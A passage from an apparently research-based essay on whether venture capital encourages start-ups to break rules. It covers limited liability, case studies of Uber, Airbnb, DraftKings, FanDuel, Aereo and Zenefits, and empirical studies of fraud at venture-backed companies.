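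Although critics of this argument doubt that many victims go unpaid, and Schley calls limited liability a "phantom problem" for that reason, some victims have recovered very little. The asbestos producer Johns-Manville, for example, concealed the dangers of its products for decades and filed for bankruptcy in 1982 while facing over 16,500 lawsuits. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Limited shareholder liability on corporate tort rethink*, no shareholder was personally liable, and as of 2019 successful claimants were receiving 5.1% of what they were owed. Hansmann and Kraakman add that bankruptcies understate the problem, because victims who have suffered $10 billion of harm may settle for $2.5 billion if the company is worth only $3 billion, and the company then survives.

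The main defence of limited liability is that investment would be much harder without it. Drawing on earlier work by Henry Manne, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) explain in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* that every share would put all of its owner's personal wealth at risk, so wealthy people would hesitate to make small investments. Hansmann and Kraakman would instead make each shareholder liable in proportion to their holding. In the invented example, the fund would then expect to owe a fifth of the $500 million expected harm, or $100 million. That is more than it expects to gain from launching, so it would seek permission first. The rule would deter the fund less if it had few assets and could go bankrupt instead of paying.

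Limited liability also does not stop people from suing investors over their own conduct. When a former employee won a judgment against the start-up Teespring and found it insolvent, he sued Hydrazine Capital, one of its investors. Strauss and Cable report in *Litigation Against Venture Capital in the Unicorn Era*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that about 25% of the active venture firms in their sample faced at least one lawsuit between 2014 and mid-2025. Most of the claims they describe are of the kind shareholders and business partners bring, such as fraud and breach of duty, so the lawsuits provide little evidence about compensation for injured strangers.

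Strauss and Cable think courts are right to hold investors liable only if they controlled the company or did something culpable themselves. Under such a rule, founder-friendly terms also protect the investor, because a fund that has given up control is harder to sue.

### Selling before the claims arrive

Investors can also sell their shares before anyone sues, since some harms take many years to appear. Hansmann and Kraakman note that even when owners dissolve a company and divide up its assets, they usually remain liable for its debts for only three to five years. Venture funds plan to sell anyway. Broughman and Wansley point out that if competitors sued a start-up for illegally pricing below cost, its original investors would probably have sold their shares before anyone won. They add that investors can ignore the lawsuit only if the people who buy their shares ignore it too.

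In the invented example, the fund's expected return from selling early depends on how much of the fine buyers take into account. Suppose that the company will owe a $2.2 billion fine if it succeeds, and that the fund plans to sell as soon as the product has millions of users. If buyers take the whole fine into account, they will value the company at $400 million at that point. With a 30% chance of getting that far, the fund expects $24 million from launching, so selling early gains it nothing. If buyers take only half of the fine into account, they will value the company at $950 million and the fund will expect $57 million. The fine would then have to be $4.4 billion to deter the fund, which is more than the company could pay.

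Buyers have good reason to look for hidden legal claims, because many courts hold that someone who buys a business and continues its product line also takes on liability for harm the product has already done. But a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *When Venture Capital's Speed Runs Ahead of Its Due Diligence*, reports that in hot markets investors often shorten or skip legal and financial checks and rely on a respected lead investor's judgement. If so, buyers are most likely to overlook these claims when funds find it easiest to sell.

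Funds can sell their shares before a company lists on the stock market. Walk (2025), in *Praise Our Lord For Secondary Markets*, quotes the seed investor Charles Hudson, who expected sales of private shares to other investors to supply 75% to 80% of the money that funds like his would return over the next five years. Such sales are not always possible. The VC Corner's *A Founder's Guide to the Secondary Market in 2026* (2026) reports that holders of about $600 million of OpenAI shares could not find buyers early in the year, while investors eagerly bought $5.5 billion of Anthropic shares.

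Many funds are also keeping their stakes in companies longer than they would like. IMD's *The Rise of Venture Capital Secondaries* attributes this partly to weak exit markets, and notes that nearly half of American private companies worth over $1 billion had raised their first venture round by 2016. An investor who holds shares for ten years is much more likely to still own them when claims are made against the company.

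Founders can also sell early. In 2015 the chief executive of Zenefits sold $10 million of his shares, months before the public learned that he had written software to help employees skip legally required training. It is unclear whether the board knew about the software when he sold the shares.

Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal deals with early sales by holding liable whoever owned shares when someone filed the claims or when managers first realised that claims were very likely, whichever came first. Owners could not avoid liability by selling in the weeks after an accident, but someone who had sold years before anyone suspected a problem would owe nothing.

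### Bold founders and cautious investors

The founder's caution in these examples depends heavily on the assumptions. In the launch-or-ask example, a founder with only $1 million in savings would prefer to launch, with a utility of 6.7 against 6.4 for asking, because failure would no longer leave them with nothing. A founder who cared only about the average payout would also launch, since launching averages $225 million and asking averages $60 million. If most founders who attract venture money would launch without being persuaded, investors are mainly selecting bold people, and Broughman and Wansley's bargain explains little.

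Some people agree that investors look for founders who tolerate risk, but argue that a fund that backed only such founders would miss many good companies, and that a founding team usually includes at least one cautious person. In *Beach Money Exits*, Wansley (2019) describes a conflict that fits this view. A founder may want to accept an offer for the company that would make them comfortable for life, while the investors want to keep going. Investors sometimes resolve this by arranging for the founder to sell some shares, although later investors may then worry that the founder has less reason to work hard.

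A founder who gives orders that break the law may also face prosecution, while a passive investor usually does not. The square-root formula leaves out this risk, so where prison is a realistic threat, the gap between founder and fund could be wider than the examples suggest.

Investors' concern for their reputations can encourage either restraint or risk. In August 2017 the venture firm Benchmark, whose stake in Uber was worth several billion dollars, sued to remove Travis Kalanick from Uber's board. He had resigned as chief executive that June. Some founders and investors responded that they would be nervous about taking Benchmark's money. A fund that wants to attract ambitious founders has reason to avoid such a fight, even when a founder it has already backed is behaving badly.

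A 2012 study by Atanasov, Ivanov and Litvak offers some evidence on the other side. It examined lawsuits against venture firms and found that the firms involved went on to make fewer investments, raise smaller funds and attract fewer partners. These findings suggest that accusations of misconduct hurt a venture firm's business, which gives a fund some reason to restrain a company whose behaviour might land the fund in court. Broughman and Wansley mistakenly cite the study as showing that venture firms suffer for suing founders.

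## What the platform companies did and what it earned their investors

Benchmark invested $9 million in Uber in 2011. The stake, which the firm went to court over in 2017, eventually brought it about $5.8 billion. Uber built that value by running what amounted to a taxi service without taxi licences. Airbnb, the fantasy-sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel, the television service Aereo and the insurance broker Zenefits also did business before they had the permission that officials or competitors thought they needed. Some of their investors made fortunes, while others lost their entire investment.

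### Uber

Uber at first avoided conflict with the taxi rules. According to *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023), it started in San Francisco as a way to order a chauffeured black car for about one and a half times the price of a taxi. A rival start-up called Sidecar then let drivers carry passengers in their own cars, and Lyft copied the idea and made it popular. Uber's managers asked the city's regulators to shut both companies down. When the city did not enforce its taxi rules, Uber adopted the same model.

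Competitors, rather than investors, seem to have prompted this change. Benchmark had invested in 2011, when Uber still relied on black cars, and Uber raised its first very large round, $258 million, in 2013, around the time of the switch. The money let Uber repeat the model in city after city. Sidecar, which had taken the legal risk first, never caught on and closed in 2015.

The best-known fight was in New York, where Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing services in 2015. As Pollman and Barry recount, Uber offered free rides to passengers who would attend a protest at City Hall, and sandwiches and T-shirts to passers-by who joined. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Anyone who pressed it saw a predicted wait of 25 minutes and a link to a petition. City Hall received over 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

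Uber's victory lasted three years, until New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in 2018 and approved minimum pay for their drivers. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers there were workers, entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday. These decisions raised Uber's costs but left it in business. By then, many American states and cities had written separate rules for ride-hailing companies, and Wansley and Weinstein note that regulators drove Uber out of only a few places, mostly abroad.

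Benchmark had also sold $900 million of its Uber shares several months before New York's cap. The company's founder, Travis Kalanick, sold $1.4 billion of his at about the same time.

Uber went public in May 2019. Broughman and Wansley put its value at the end of the first day at about $76 billion, while Wansley and Weinstein give $69.7 billion. The difference is probably due to different share counts. Uber was worth $82.4 billion at the offer price, and a first-day fall of just over 7% brings that to about $76 billion. The lower figure presumably excludes shares that employees had been promised but did not yet own.

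Investors' returns depended on when they bought. Benchmark turned $9 million into $5.8 billion, more than 600 times its investment. That would pay for 725 complete failures at a fund that put $8 million into each company, like the hypothetical one described earlier. Investors who bought at Uber's last private valuation, which was also $76 billion, had made nothing by the end of the first day of trading.

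In 2016 a team of economists that included Steven Levitt and an Uber employee estimated that Uber's standard service was worth $6.8 billion more to American riders in 2015 than they paid for it. Uber's operating loss in 2015 was $1.3 billion, so investors' subsidies can account for only a small part of that benefit. Even Wansley and Weinstein, severe critics of Uber, say that its defiance of the taxi rules may have been good for society, because it broke a medallion system that worked like a cartel and kept fares high.

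The estimate does not count the losses of people who had followed the old rules. Leading taxi companies went bankrupt, and Wansley and Weinstein report that more than a dozen taxi drivers killed themselves. They ask whether cities could have reformed the system without ruining law-abiding drivers. By 2017, Uber and Lyft had taken most of the trade in San Francisco, providing 15% of vehicle trips within the city compared with 1% for taxis.

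### Pricing below cost to win a market

Uber's fares were low partly because its investors paid for part of each ride. A 2014 advertisement offered rides at half the price of a taxi. Taxi companies in most cities could not cut their fares in response because regulation fixed them. Uber raised around $24 billion before it went public, and its operating losses from 2014 to 2018 totaled about $12 billion.

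A new platform has a good reason to lose money at first. Riders will not use an app with few drivers, and drivers will not join one with few riders, so the company pays both to sign up. Wansley and Weinstein accept this but argue that Uber kept its subsidies long after it had enough riders and drivers. Many people also had Lyft's app and could switch in seconds, so, on this account, Uber could keep its lead only by keeping prices low. Bill Gurley, the Benchmark partner on Uber's board, wrote in 2014 that Uber's users were highly sensitive to price.

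Predatory pricing means selling below cost to drive out rivals, then raising prices once they have gone. It violates American antitrust law but is very hard for a victim to prove. Since 1993 the Supreme Court has required proof that the company priced below its costs and had a realistic prospect of winning back its losses later. According to a transcript from the FTC, a federal competition agency, the court preferred to miss some genuine cases rather than risk punishing companies for low prices in general.

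Wansley and Weinstein argue that venture investors can profit even if the company never recovers its losses, provided that the people who buy their shares believe it will. Suppose a start-up spends $5 billion on a price war that gives it a 20% chance of earning $20 billion in profits and otherwise earns it nothing. The price war brings in only $4 billion on average, so a company spending its own money would not start it. But if buyers think the chance of success is 50%, they will value the company at $10 billion once its rivals have left. Early investors who paid $500 million for a fifth of the company can then sell for $2 billion, leaving the buyers with shares worth $800 million on average.

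A private company is well placed to do this because it does not have to publish its accounts, so its rivals and the banks that lend to them may conclude that it has found a cheaper way to operate. The danger for investors comes when the company seeks a stock-market listing and has to make its accounts public. The office-rental company WeWork had to abandon its first attempt to list soon after publishing its figures. Benchmark still made hundreds of millions of dollars on WeWork, according to Broughman and Wansley, although WeWork filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

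Uber fits the theory less well now than it did when Wansley and Weinstein published their article. Analysts still doubted then that its profits would last, but the company later reported operating profits of $1.1 billion for 2023 and $2.8 billion for 2024. Investors who bought at the listing may therefore have judged its prospects correctly. Wansley and Weinstein also point out that fares on Uber and Lyft rose by 92% between January 2018 and July 2021. The news report they cite attributes the increase to a shortage of drivers, so it may not be a case of companies raising prices after beating their competitors.

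Cheap rides also helped Uber politically. Broughman and Wansley observe that a company trying to change the law may benefit from serving customers at a loss, because they may become supporters. They add that competitors who wait for the law to change may then struggle to displace the company that moved first. Wansley and Weinstein, writing about Uber, think that breaking the taxi rules gave it speed but no lasting advantage, since anyone could operate under the new rules once they existed. Uber's share of the American ride-hailing market fell from over 90% in early 2015 to about 76% in 2023, which is still a substantial lead.

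### Airbnb

San Francisco used to prohibit residents from renting out their homes for less than 30 days, and many other cities reserved short stays for hotels. Airbnb listed homes in these cities anyway. Much of the legal risk fell on its hosts, who could be fined for renting out a room, while the company presented itself as a website that introduced hosts to guests.

In 2014 San Francisco legalised short rentals by permanent residents who registered with the city, and limited them to 90 nights a year when the host was away. Opponents thought the law too lenient and put Proposition F on the ballot in November 2015. It would have lowered the limit to 75 nights a year, applied it whether or not the host was there, and made it easier for neighbours to sue. Airbnb spent more than $8 million opposing the measure, and voters rejected it by about 55% to 45%.

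Airbnb went public in December 2020. Its share price more than doubled on the first day, and Broughman and Wansley put the company's value at the close at about $101 billion. That figure overstates what its early investors could have collected at the time, because existing shareholders usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, and the price would fall if they all sold at once.

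New York was stricter than San Francisco. Since 2010 state law had prohibited renting out a whole apartment for less than 30 days in most apartment buildings, but inspectors had to find offending hosts one at a time. In September 2023 the city began enforcing a law that covered the platforms as well as the hosts. Airbnb could no longer process a short booking unless the host had registered with the city, and the city would register only hosts who stayed in the home with no more than two guests. Most of Airbnb's short-stay listings in New York disappeared. By then the company had been public for almost three years, which had given its original investors plenty of time to sell.

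Airbnb gave travellers more choice and often a cheaper room, and hosts earned money from unused space. Tenants bore part of the cost. The economists Barron, Kung and Proserpio found in 2021 that a 1% increase in Airbnb listings raised rents by about 0.018% in a typical American neighbourhood. If listings doubled, rents would rise by a little over 1%, which is small for one household but adds up across a city.

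Uber's riders mostly lived in the city whose rules it was breaking, and they could complain to their own mayor if the city restricted the service. Airbnb's guests lived elsewhere, so the company had to rely for local political support on its hosts, who were fewer. This may be one reason New York could impose much harsher limits on Airbnb than on Uber.

### DraftKings and FanDuel

New York legalized paid fantasy contests less than a year after its attorney general ordered DraftKings and FanDuel to stop offering them there. The attorney general had also accused the companies of misleading casual players about their chances, when a small group of heavy players took most of the winnings. In October 2016, each company paid $6 million to settle claims about its advertising, a small fraction of what the advertisements had cost.

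A more valuable legal change came in May 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that stopped most states from legalising sports betting. New Jersey, rather than the companies, had fought the case for years on behalf of its casinos and racetracks. DraftKings and FanDuel, which already had millions of sports fans as customers, quickly moved into betting. DraftKings listed in April 2020 in a deal that valued it at about $3.3 billion.

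Days after the ruling, FanDuel agreed to combine with the American business of the bookmaker Paddy Power Betfair, in a deal that valued FanDuel at $465 million. Its preferred shareholders, among them the investment firms KKR and Shamrock, had a right to the first $559 million, so the founders and employees who held ordinary shares got nothing. In December 2020 the bookmaker, by then renamed Flutter, agreed to pay about $4.2 billion for the 37% of FanDuel that the former investors still held. The founders sued, arguing that the board had set the 2018 valuation too low.

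FanDuel's founders took the legal risk and the law changed in their favour, but the reward went to their investors because of the liquidation preference. A founder who knew of this case might well ask to sell some shares early before agreeing to take a similar risk.

Legal contests offered protections that illegal bookmakers would not. They also made it much easier to gamble, and people who lose more than they can afford do not sign petitions.

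### Aereo

Cable companies have to pay broadcasters for permission to carry their channels, but anyone may put up an antenna and watch those channels free. Aereo tried to use the second rule to avoid the first. StreamTV Insider reports that it used huge numbers of dime-sized antennas to stream broadcast television over the internet for around $12 a month. Aereo assigned each antenna to one customer at a time and argued that it was merely renting out equipment, so nobody was publicly performing the programmes.

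Aereo launched in New York in March 2012, and broadcasters sued. Two federal courts refused to shut the service down while the case continued, so its legal argument was plausible. But in June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against it 6–3. The company tried to relaunch as a kind of cable provider, failed, and filed for bankruptcy that November.

Aereo's backers had invested about $97 million, as Advanced Television reports. They included the media executive Barry Diller and, according to Variety, the venture firms Highland Capital Partners and FirstMark Capital. TiVo paid $1 million for the company's trademarks and customer lists, and two other buyers paid $545,000 for equipment and patents, according to Digital TV Europe's *Aereo assets fetch under US$2 million*.

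ABI's *Aereo Settlement with Broadcasters Wins Court Approval* reports that the broadcasters settled copyright claims of more than $99 million for $950,000, less than the lawyers and other bankruptcy experts received. It also reports that other unsecured creditors expected about 10% of what Aereo owed them. Shareholders rank behind creditors, so they could expect nothing, but limited liability meant they did not have to cover Aereo's unpaid debts.

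Aereo paid closer attention to the wording of the law than Uber did and had satisfied customers who wanted cheap television, but neither protected it from a private lawsuit.

### Zenefits

Zenefits gave small businesses free software for managing their staff, and earned over 90% of its revenue from commissions on the health insurance it sold them. Each state requires people who sell insurance there to hold a state licence. California also required 52 hours of approved study before the licensing exam.

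The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2017) describes how Zenefits got round these requirements. The SEC, which polices what companies tell investors, issued the order as part of a settlement in which Zenefits and its founder, Parker Conrad, neither admitted nor denied the findings. In June 2013 Conrad gave some of his staff a small program he had written that kept the study course's timer running when nobody was at the computer. Managers passed it on to new employees and repaired it when it broke. About 100 people received instructions for using it, although they still had to pass the exam.

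Unlicensed selling was a larger problem. By the start of 2014 Zenefits was seeking customers in all 50 states, but until January 2015 it did not require its sales staff to get licences outside California and Arizona. By mid-2015 it had almost 1,500 employees. Zenefits later estimated that staff who may have lacked the right licence sold nearly 2,000 of the roughly 8,000 policies it sold in California in 2014 and 2015.

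According to the order, before investors put $500 million into Zenefits in May 2015, at a valuation of $4.5 billion, the company told them that some staff "may have" sold insurance in states where they had no licence, and that Washington State was investigating. When one investor asked how many people were involved and what the penalties would be, Zenefits answered that it was more than 90% compliant and that past violations might cost $5,000 to $10,000. In fact, at least 40 state regulators took action, and the penalties came to more than $11 million, about a third of it suspended.

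These investors did not know about Conrad's program, and Zenefits misled them about the scale of the unlicensed selling. But they knew that some staff had probably broken the law, and they invested after hearing that the fine would be small. The investor who asked questions did check, and might have insisted on proper licensing or refused to invest if Zenefits had answered accurately.

When journalists began asking about licences in November 2015, Zenefits reported itself to the regulators. Conrad resigned the following February. *Rippling*, a company profile by the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, says the lead investor on the board had asked him to step down as chief executive and oversee the product instead. The California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Commissioner’s Enforcement Action against Zenefits Results in Multi-Million Dollar Penalty* (2016) announced a $7 million penalty.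 The commissioner called the company's approach "a bad strategy" that other start-ups should not follow.

The fines were small beside the $500 million that Zenefits had just raised. Its investors imposed a much larger cost in June 2016, when they agreed to drop their legal claims in exchange for more of the company, now valued at $2 billion. Primack (2016), in *Will Ex-Zenefits Employees Sue The Company?*, reports that the latest round's investors increased their stake from around 11% to 25%. That stake was worth the $500 million they had paid, so on paper they lost nothing, while the value of Conrad's holdings fell by about $67 million and employees with ordinary shares also lost out. What the investors finally recovered is not public. The investment firm Francisco Partners later owned Zenefits, and TriNet (2021) did not disclose the price when it announced that it was buying the company.

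Conrad was soon running another venture-backed company. He announced Rippling, which also makes software for managing employees, in March 2017, and surrendered his California insurance licence in May 2018, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. In 2019 Kleiner Perkins led a funding round for Rippling with $25 million, the firm's largest early-stage investment until then. According to Kleiner Perkins' *Rippling*, the partners received critical emails about the deal but thought press coverage had led people to misjudge Conrad. By May 2025 Rippling was worth $16.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Workforce management startup Rippling raises $450M at $16.8B valuation* (2025).

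A serious compliance scandal evidently did not stop this founder from raising money, but it may have made him more careful. Kleiner Perkins, which has an interest in presenting its investment favourably, says Rippling's team knew nobody would give them the benefit of the doubt and made sure the insurance product was "airtight" before launching it.

### How far five famous cases can take the argument

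These histories show that starting without permission is a real strategy and that it can earn investors extraordinary returns. They cannot show how often it succeeds, because writers chose these companies for being famous. Benchmark's gain on Uber was about 60 times the $97 million that Aereo's backers lost, so funds could profit from the strategy even if it nearly always failed.

The cases also don't establish whether investors caused the behaviour. Broughman and Wansley partly infer investors' influence from the fact that many venture-backed companies behave alike, but a selection effect would produce the same pattern. The timing at Zenefits points towards the founder, since Conrad shared his program seven months before the company completed its first major funding round. But the unlicensed selling grew with a sales force that investors' money had paid for. Uber had the example of Lyft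 and Sidecar before it received billions of dollars from investors. Money clearly increased the scale of the rule-breaking at both companies, but the evidence that it made them willing to break rules is much weaker.

| Company | Rule | What it did first | Response | Legal outcome | Result for investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Taxi licences and fixed fares | Carried passengers in drivers' own cars | Many cities held back; New York dropped a cap in 2015 and adopted one in 2018 | New ride-hailing rules in many places | Benchmark turned $9 million into about $5.8 billion; the last private buyers had no gain on the first day |
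| Airbnb | Limits on short rentals | Listed homes regardless | San Francisco legalised; New York tightened enforcement in 2023 | Legal in many cities, within limits | Company worth about $101 billion after its first day |
| DraftKings and FanDuel | State gambling laws | Took paid entries in 45 states | New York ordered them to stop | New York legalised contests in 2016; states could allow sports betting from 2018 | DraftKings listed at about $3.3 billion; FanDuel's investors gained and its founders got nothing |
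| Aereo | Copyright | Streamed channels without broadcasters' consent | Broadcasters sued | Supreme Court defeat in 2014, then bankruptcy | Lost about $97 million |
| Zenefits | Insurance licences | Sold policies through unlicensed staff | At least 40 state regulators took action | Over $11 million in state penalties | Valuation fell from $4.5 billion to $2 billion; the latest investors received more shares |

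## What large samples show about venture-backed firms and misconduct

To find out whether venture-backed companies misbehave more often than others, researchers need records on thousands of companies, including obscure ones, and a comparison group that never took venture money. The most thorough attempt so far is *Venture Fraud* (Dyck, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 614 cases of alleged fraud at American venture-backed start-ups founded since 2000. A revision raised the count to 654 and kept the main conclusions. The detailed estimates below come from the first version, published in February 2026.

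### How the researchers counted fraud

The cases came from the SEC, federal prosecutors, shareholder class actions, other court records and news reports. In 512 of them, the authorities won or settled, or a private lawsuit got past dismissal. The other 102 were dismissed lawsuits and unproven reports. The researchers kept these because judges often dismiss cases on procedural grounds. One judge, for example, sent a claim against the start-up Spartan Micro to arbitration without considering whether it was true. "Fraud" in the study therefore means a serious accusation, whether or not it was proved.

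Among venture-backed companies that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% faced such an accusation at some point. The share committing fraud in any given year rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Tougher enforcement probably doesn't explain the rise, because over roughly the same period the rate fell among companies owned by private equity funds and was flat or falling among listed companies.

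The study covers only deception, meaning cases where a company or its founder allegedly misled someone about something important, such as its revenue, its customers or whether its technology worked. The researchers left out antitrust and labour violations, bribery, insider trading, and SEC cases about acting as a broker without registering. That last category is close to the behaviour that critics of venture capital complain about. Uber's unlicensed taxi service would not count, and Zenefits could qualify only because of what it told investors about its unlicensed sales.

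Investors were among the victims in 89% of the SEC cases, so the study is mostly about founders who deceived the people funding them. It measures evasion of regulators only indirectly. Founders who lie to investors may also be more likely to ignore permit rules, but the study does not test this.

### Why compare companies that have just listed

Comparing private companies with and without venture money would be misleading. Venture-backed companies file documents when they raise money, appear in commercial databases and attract journalists, so their frauds are more likely to be discovered. Class actions against private companies are also rare, because each investor must prove that they personally relied on the false statement. Investors in Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison, faced this problem.

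Companies listed on a stock market all face similar scrutiny, because they must publish accounts and law firms look for grounds to sue on behalf of shareholders. Dyck and colleagues therefore compared about 4,100 newly listed companies, counting class actions over conduct that began within two years of listing. They assumed that such early fraud reflected how the company was run while it was private.

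From 2002 to 2023, 8.6% of the venture-backed companies faced such a lawsuit, compared with 3.4% of the others. Part of the difference arises because venture funds favour certain industries and fast-growing companies. After the researchers adjusted for industry, year, size and revenue growth, a gap of 4.4 percentage points remained. That is 54% of the average rate among the companies compared, which is therefore about 8%. The paper's abstract describes venture-backed companies as "54% more likely" to face fraud charges, but this understates the relative difference, because companies without venture money had a below-average rate.

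A class action usually follows a sharp fall in the share price. If venture-backed companies have more volatile shares, they could attract more lawsuits without being more dishonest, and size and revenue growth only partly capture volatility. The gap persisted when the researchers counted only settlements above $3 million, so nuisance lawsuits probably didn't produce it. But bigger price falls also lead to bigger settlements, so volatility could still explain some of the gap.

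The comparison also leaves out every company that never went public, so it can't show whether venture-backed companies that failed early or were sold privately were more dishonest than similar companies without venture money.

The gap came mainly from the years 2013 to 2023. The researchers found no statistically significant difference for the years 2002 to 2012. Venture funds depended on a few huge winners in both periods, so power-law returns alone are a poor explanation. A better candidate is something that changed, such as how much money was available or how much control investors gave up.

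### Using local venture supply to isolate cause

The gap could still be a selection effect, with investors favouring founders already inclined to exaggerate. To test this, Dyck and colleagues used differences in how much venture money was available in a company's home state around when it was founded.

Suppose two similar companies start in the same year, one in a state with many venture funds and the other in a state with few. The first is more likely to get venture funding, for reasons unrelated to its founder's honesty. If companies that start in states with more venture funds later face more fraud lawsuits, venture funding is a likely cause. Economists call the local supply of venture capital an instrumental variable when they use it this way. The method works only if that supply affects fraud lawsuits solely by making venture funding more likely.

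The method again linked venture backing to more lawsuits, with a larger estimated effect than in the simple comparison. The researchers infer that dishonest founders were, if anything, less likely to get venture money. That would favour a treatment effect over a selection effect.

Two problems weaken this inference. The method mainly measures the effect on companies that got funding because money was plentiful and would not have got it elsewhere. Investors may have checked these companies least carefully, so a larger estimate could reflect their characteristics rather than a general tendency among investors to avoid dishonest founders. States with abundant venture money may also have a more boastful business culture or more lawyers who specialise in suing start-ups. California, the centre of the industry, is among the states with the highest rates of venture fraud.

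Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show how the money changed behaviour. Investors might have demanded impossible growth, or they might have been so eager to invest that they stopped asking questions.

### Founder control, crowded ownership and hot markets

Michael Ewens and Nadya Malenko found that venture investors controlled the board after the second funding round in 60% of start-ups in 2003 but only 25% in 2013. They attribute the change to private money being plentiful and start-ups needing less of it, which gave founders more bargaining power. Dyck and colleagues extended these data and found that the trend towards founder control levelled off around 2018.

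The researchers then followed almost 79,000 venture-backed companies from founding to see what predicted when a fraud began. They classed a board as founder-controlled if founders and other executives held more than half the seats, or exactly half while investors held fewer. Companies with such boards were 88% more likely to commit fraud than those where investors held or shared control. Fraud was rare overall, beginning in about 7 of every 10,000 company-years.

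The table shows other results from the same analysis, except for the last row, which comes from a separate comparison of companies by the market where they first raised money.

| Difference between companies | Fraud more likely by | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| One more investor | 8.4% | Each leaves the monitoring to others |
| Share of investors other than independent venture firms higher by 10 percentage points | 8.4% | Weaker monitors, such as mutual funds and wealthy individuals |
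| Share of capital with a liquidation preference above the amount invested higher by 10 points | 15% | Founder gets little from a modest success |
| Valuation 10% higher | 28% | Pressure to meet expectations, or more attention from people who might sue |
| Markedly hotter market at the first funding round | 27% | Laxer checks, weaker terms or higher expectations |

"Markedly hotter" means that early-stage valuations in the company's industry were one standard deviation higher relative to the money raised. Davis reports in *VC-Backed Startups Commit More Fraud, and Researchers Think They Know Why* that the effect of hot markets is 19% in the later version. To test whether hot markets cause misconduct, the researchers also used the money that pension funds and others had put into buyout funds. That money tends to rise and fall with venture funding but should have little to do with start-up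 founders' honesty. This method gave a much larger estimate of 139%.

The current AI boom could have the same effect. Tim Weiss, who studies fraud by entrepreneurs, told Davis that conditions in AI are exactly the kind that tempt founders into fraud. The data cannot confirm this yet, because venture fraud rates have followed valuations with a lag of two to three years and the case records end in 2023, soon after the boom began.

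ECGI's *Venture Capital Has a Fraud Problem*, a summary by the four researchers, argues that fraud stems mainly from founders' incentives and constraints rather than from who the founders are. In their analysis, governance had 5.6 times the predictive power of founders' characteristics. But the characteristics they measured were age, gender, attendance at a top university, previous start-up experience and whether the founder worked alone. None of these measures honesty or willingness to take risks. A dishonest founder might also bargain harder for control of the board, in which case the founder's character would explain both the control and the fraud.

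The link with board control held when the researchers compared different years within the same company, so a fixed trait of the founder cannot fully explain it. The link could still be misleading if founders seek more control once they have something to hide. The researchers describe these results as correlations.

### Fewer reported weaknesses in financial controls

Other research suggests that venture investors supervise companies well. *Does Venture Capital Backing Improve Disclosure Controls and Procedures?* (Cumming, Hass and colleagues, 2022) examines 694 American companies that listed between 2002 and 2018. By law, a listed company's managers must report any material weakness in its financial controls, meaning a flaw serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Venture-backed companies reported fewer material weaknesses than the others in the three years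 after listing.

That held for narrow accounting problems and for broader ones, such as a poor example set by senior managers. When venture-backed companies did report a weakness, they were more likely than other companies to later correct that year's accounts. Cumming and colleagues conclude that the venture-backed companies' reports were more informative.

Managers report the weaknesses themselves, so these findings could also arise if venture-backed companies admitted only their worst problems. They would then report fewer weaknesses, and a larger share of those reports would lead to corrections. Earlier research cited in the study makes this explanation less likely, since it found that venture-backed companies corrected their accounts less often overall.

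Venture-backed companies can also have better controls and still face more fraud lawsuits, because an experienced finance department can prevent bookkeeping errors but may not stop a chief executive from exaggerating what the product can do. The period matters too, because more than half of the years in the study of controls fall before 2013, when venture-backed companies did not yet face significantly more lawsuits.

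### Who suffers after a fraud

Investors have their own reasons to prevent fraud. Tian, Udell and Yu (2016) examined venture-backed companies that listed between 1995 and 2005 and later faced lawsuits over false accounts from around the time of the listing. Their venture investors later had more difficulty with limited partners, other venture firms and the banks that manage listings.

Lyu and Shen (2023), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, found a similar effect at an earlier stage. After funding a scam start-up, venture firms cut back on new investments and checked companies more carefully, and their own investors gave them less money.

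Founders seem to face milder consequences. Dyck and colleagues matched each accused founder with one who had never been accused but worked in the same sector, was about the same age and had started as many companies. Over the next six years, the accused founders started slightly more venture-backed companies than the others, though the difference was close to zero. Parker Conrad, who raised money for Rippling after leaving Zenefits, was apparently not unusual.

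The researchers conclude that the venture market does not punish fraudulent founders. However, accused founders have often lost their jobs and are free to start another company, while the founders they are compared with may still be running their first. If investors did not object to the accusations, one might therefore expect accused founders to start noticeably more companies. Investors could be punishing them to some extent even if both groups start the same number. The comparison also does not show whether accused founders had to accept worse terms. The sample includes dismissed cases, so some of the accused founders had done nothing wrong.

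The penalties that Tian and co-authors found give venture firms a reason to prevent false accounting in particular. Limited partners and stock-market investors lose money when a company's accounts turn out to be false, so they have good reason to avoid the venture firm that backed it. They have much less reason to avoid a firm whose portfolio company broke taxi rules and earned them large returns.

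Lawsuits against venture firms themselves are a poor guide to how well they behave. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Strauss and Cable show that the number of lawsuits has risen gradually with venture activity rather than jumping after scandals. Larger, better-established firms are more likely to be sued than small or new ones, probably because they can pay. When courts make one type of claim harder to win, lawyers switch to another. Claims that investors had breached their duties to a company or its shareholders eventually made up nearly 40% of the lawsuits, while business claims such as unjust enrichment and interference with contracts rose and fell.

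The same caution applies to lawsuits against start-ups. Companies that raised more money in their first round are accused of fraud more often, which may mean that they cheat more or that plaintiffs have more to gain by suing them.

### The missing study of regulatory violations

The most direct test of the criticism would compare how often venture-backed and other companies operate without permits, underpay workers or break safety rules. Large studies of this kind are hard to find. Researchers could attempt one by matching regulators' inspection records to when companies raised money, although inspectors may visit well-known companies more often.

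The nearest substitute for evidence on misconduct is research on social responsibility. Portland State University's *New PSU study spotlights the dark side of venture capitalist funding* describes research by Ekin Alakent, Sinan Goktan and Theodore Khoury, who found that venture-backed companies had poorer records on social responsibility than other companies and improved more slowly. Venture-backed companies whose investors had a stated commitment to responsible investing did significantly better.

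Social responsibility covers things like wages and carbon emissions, where a company can do badly without breaking any law. The venture-backed companies were also less profitable and had lower sales, so they may have had less to spend on social responsibility. Companies with responsible investors did better, perhaps because those investors improved them or because they chose better companies to begin with.

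### Poor monitoring or pressure to grow

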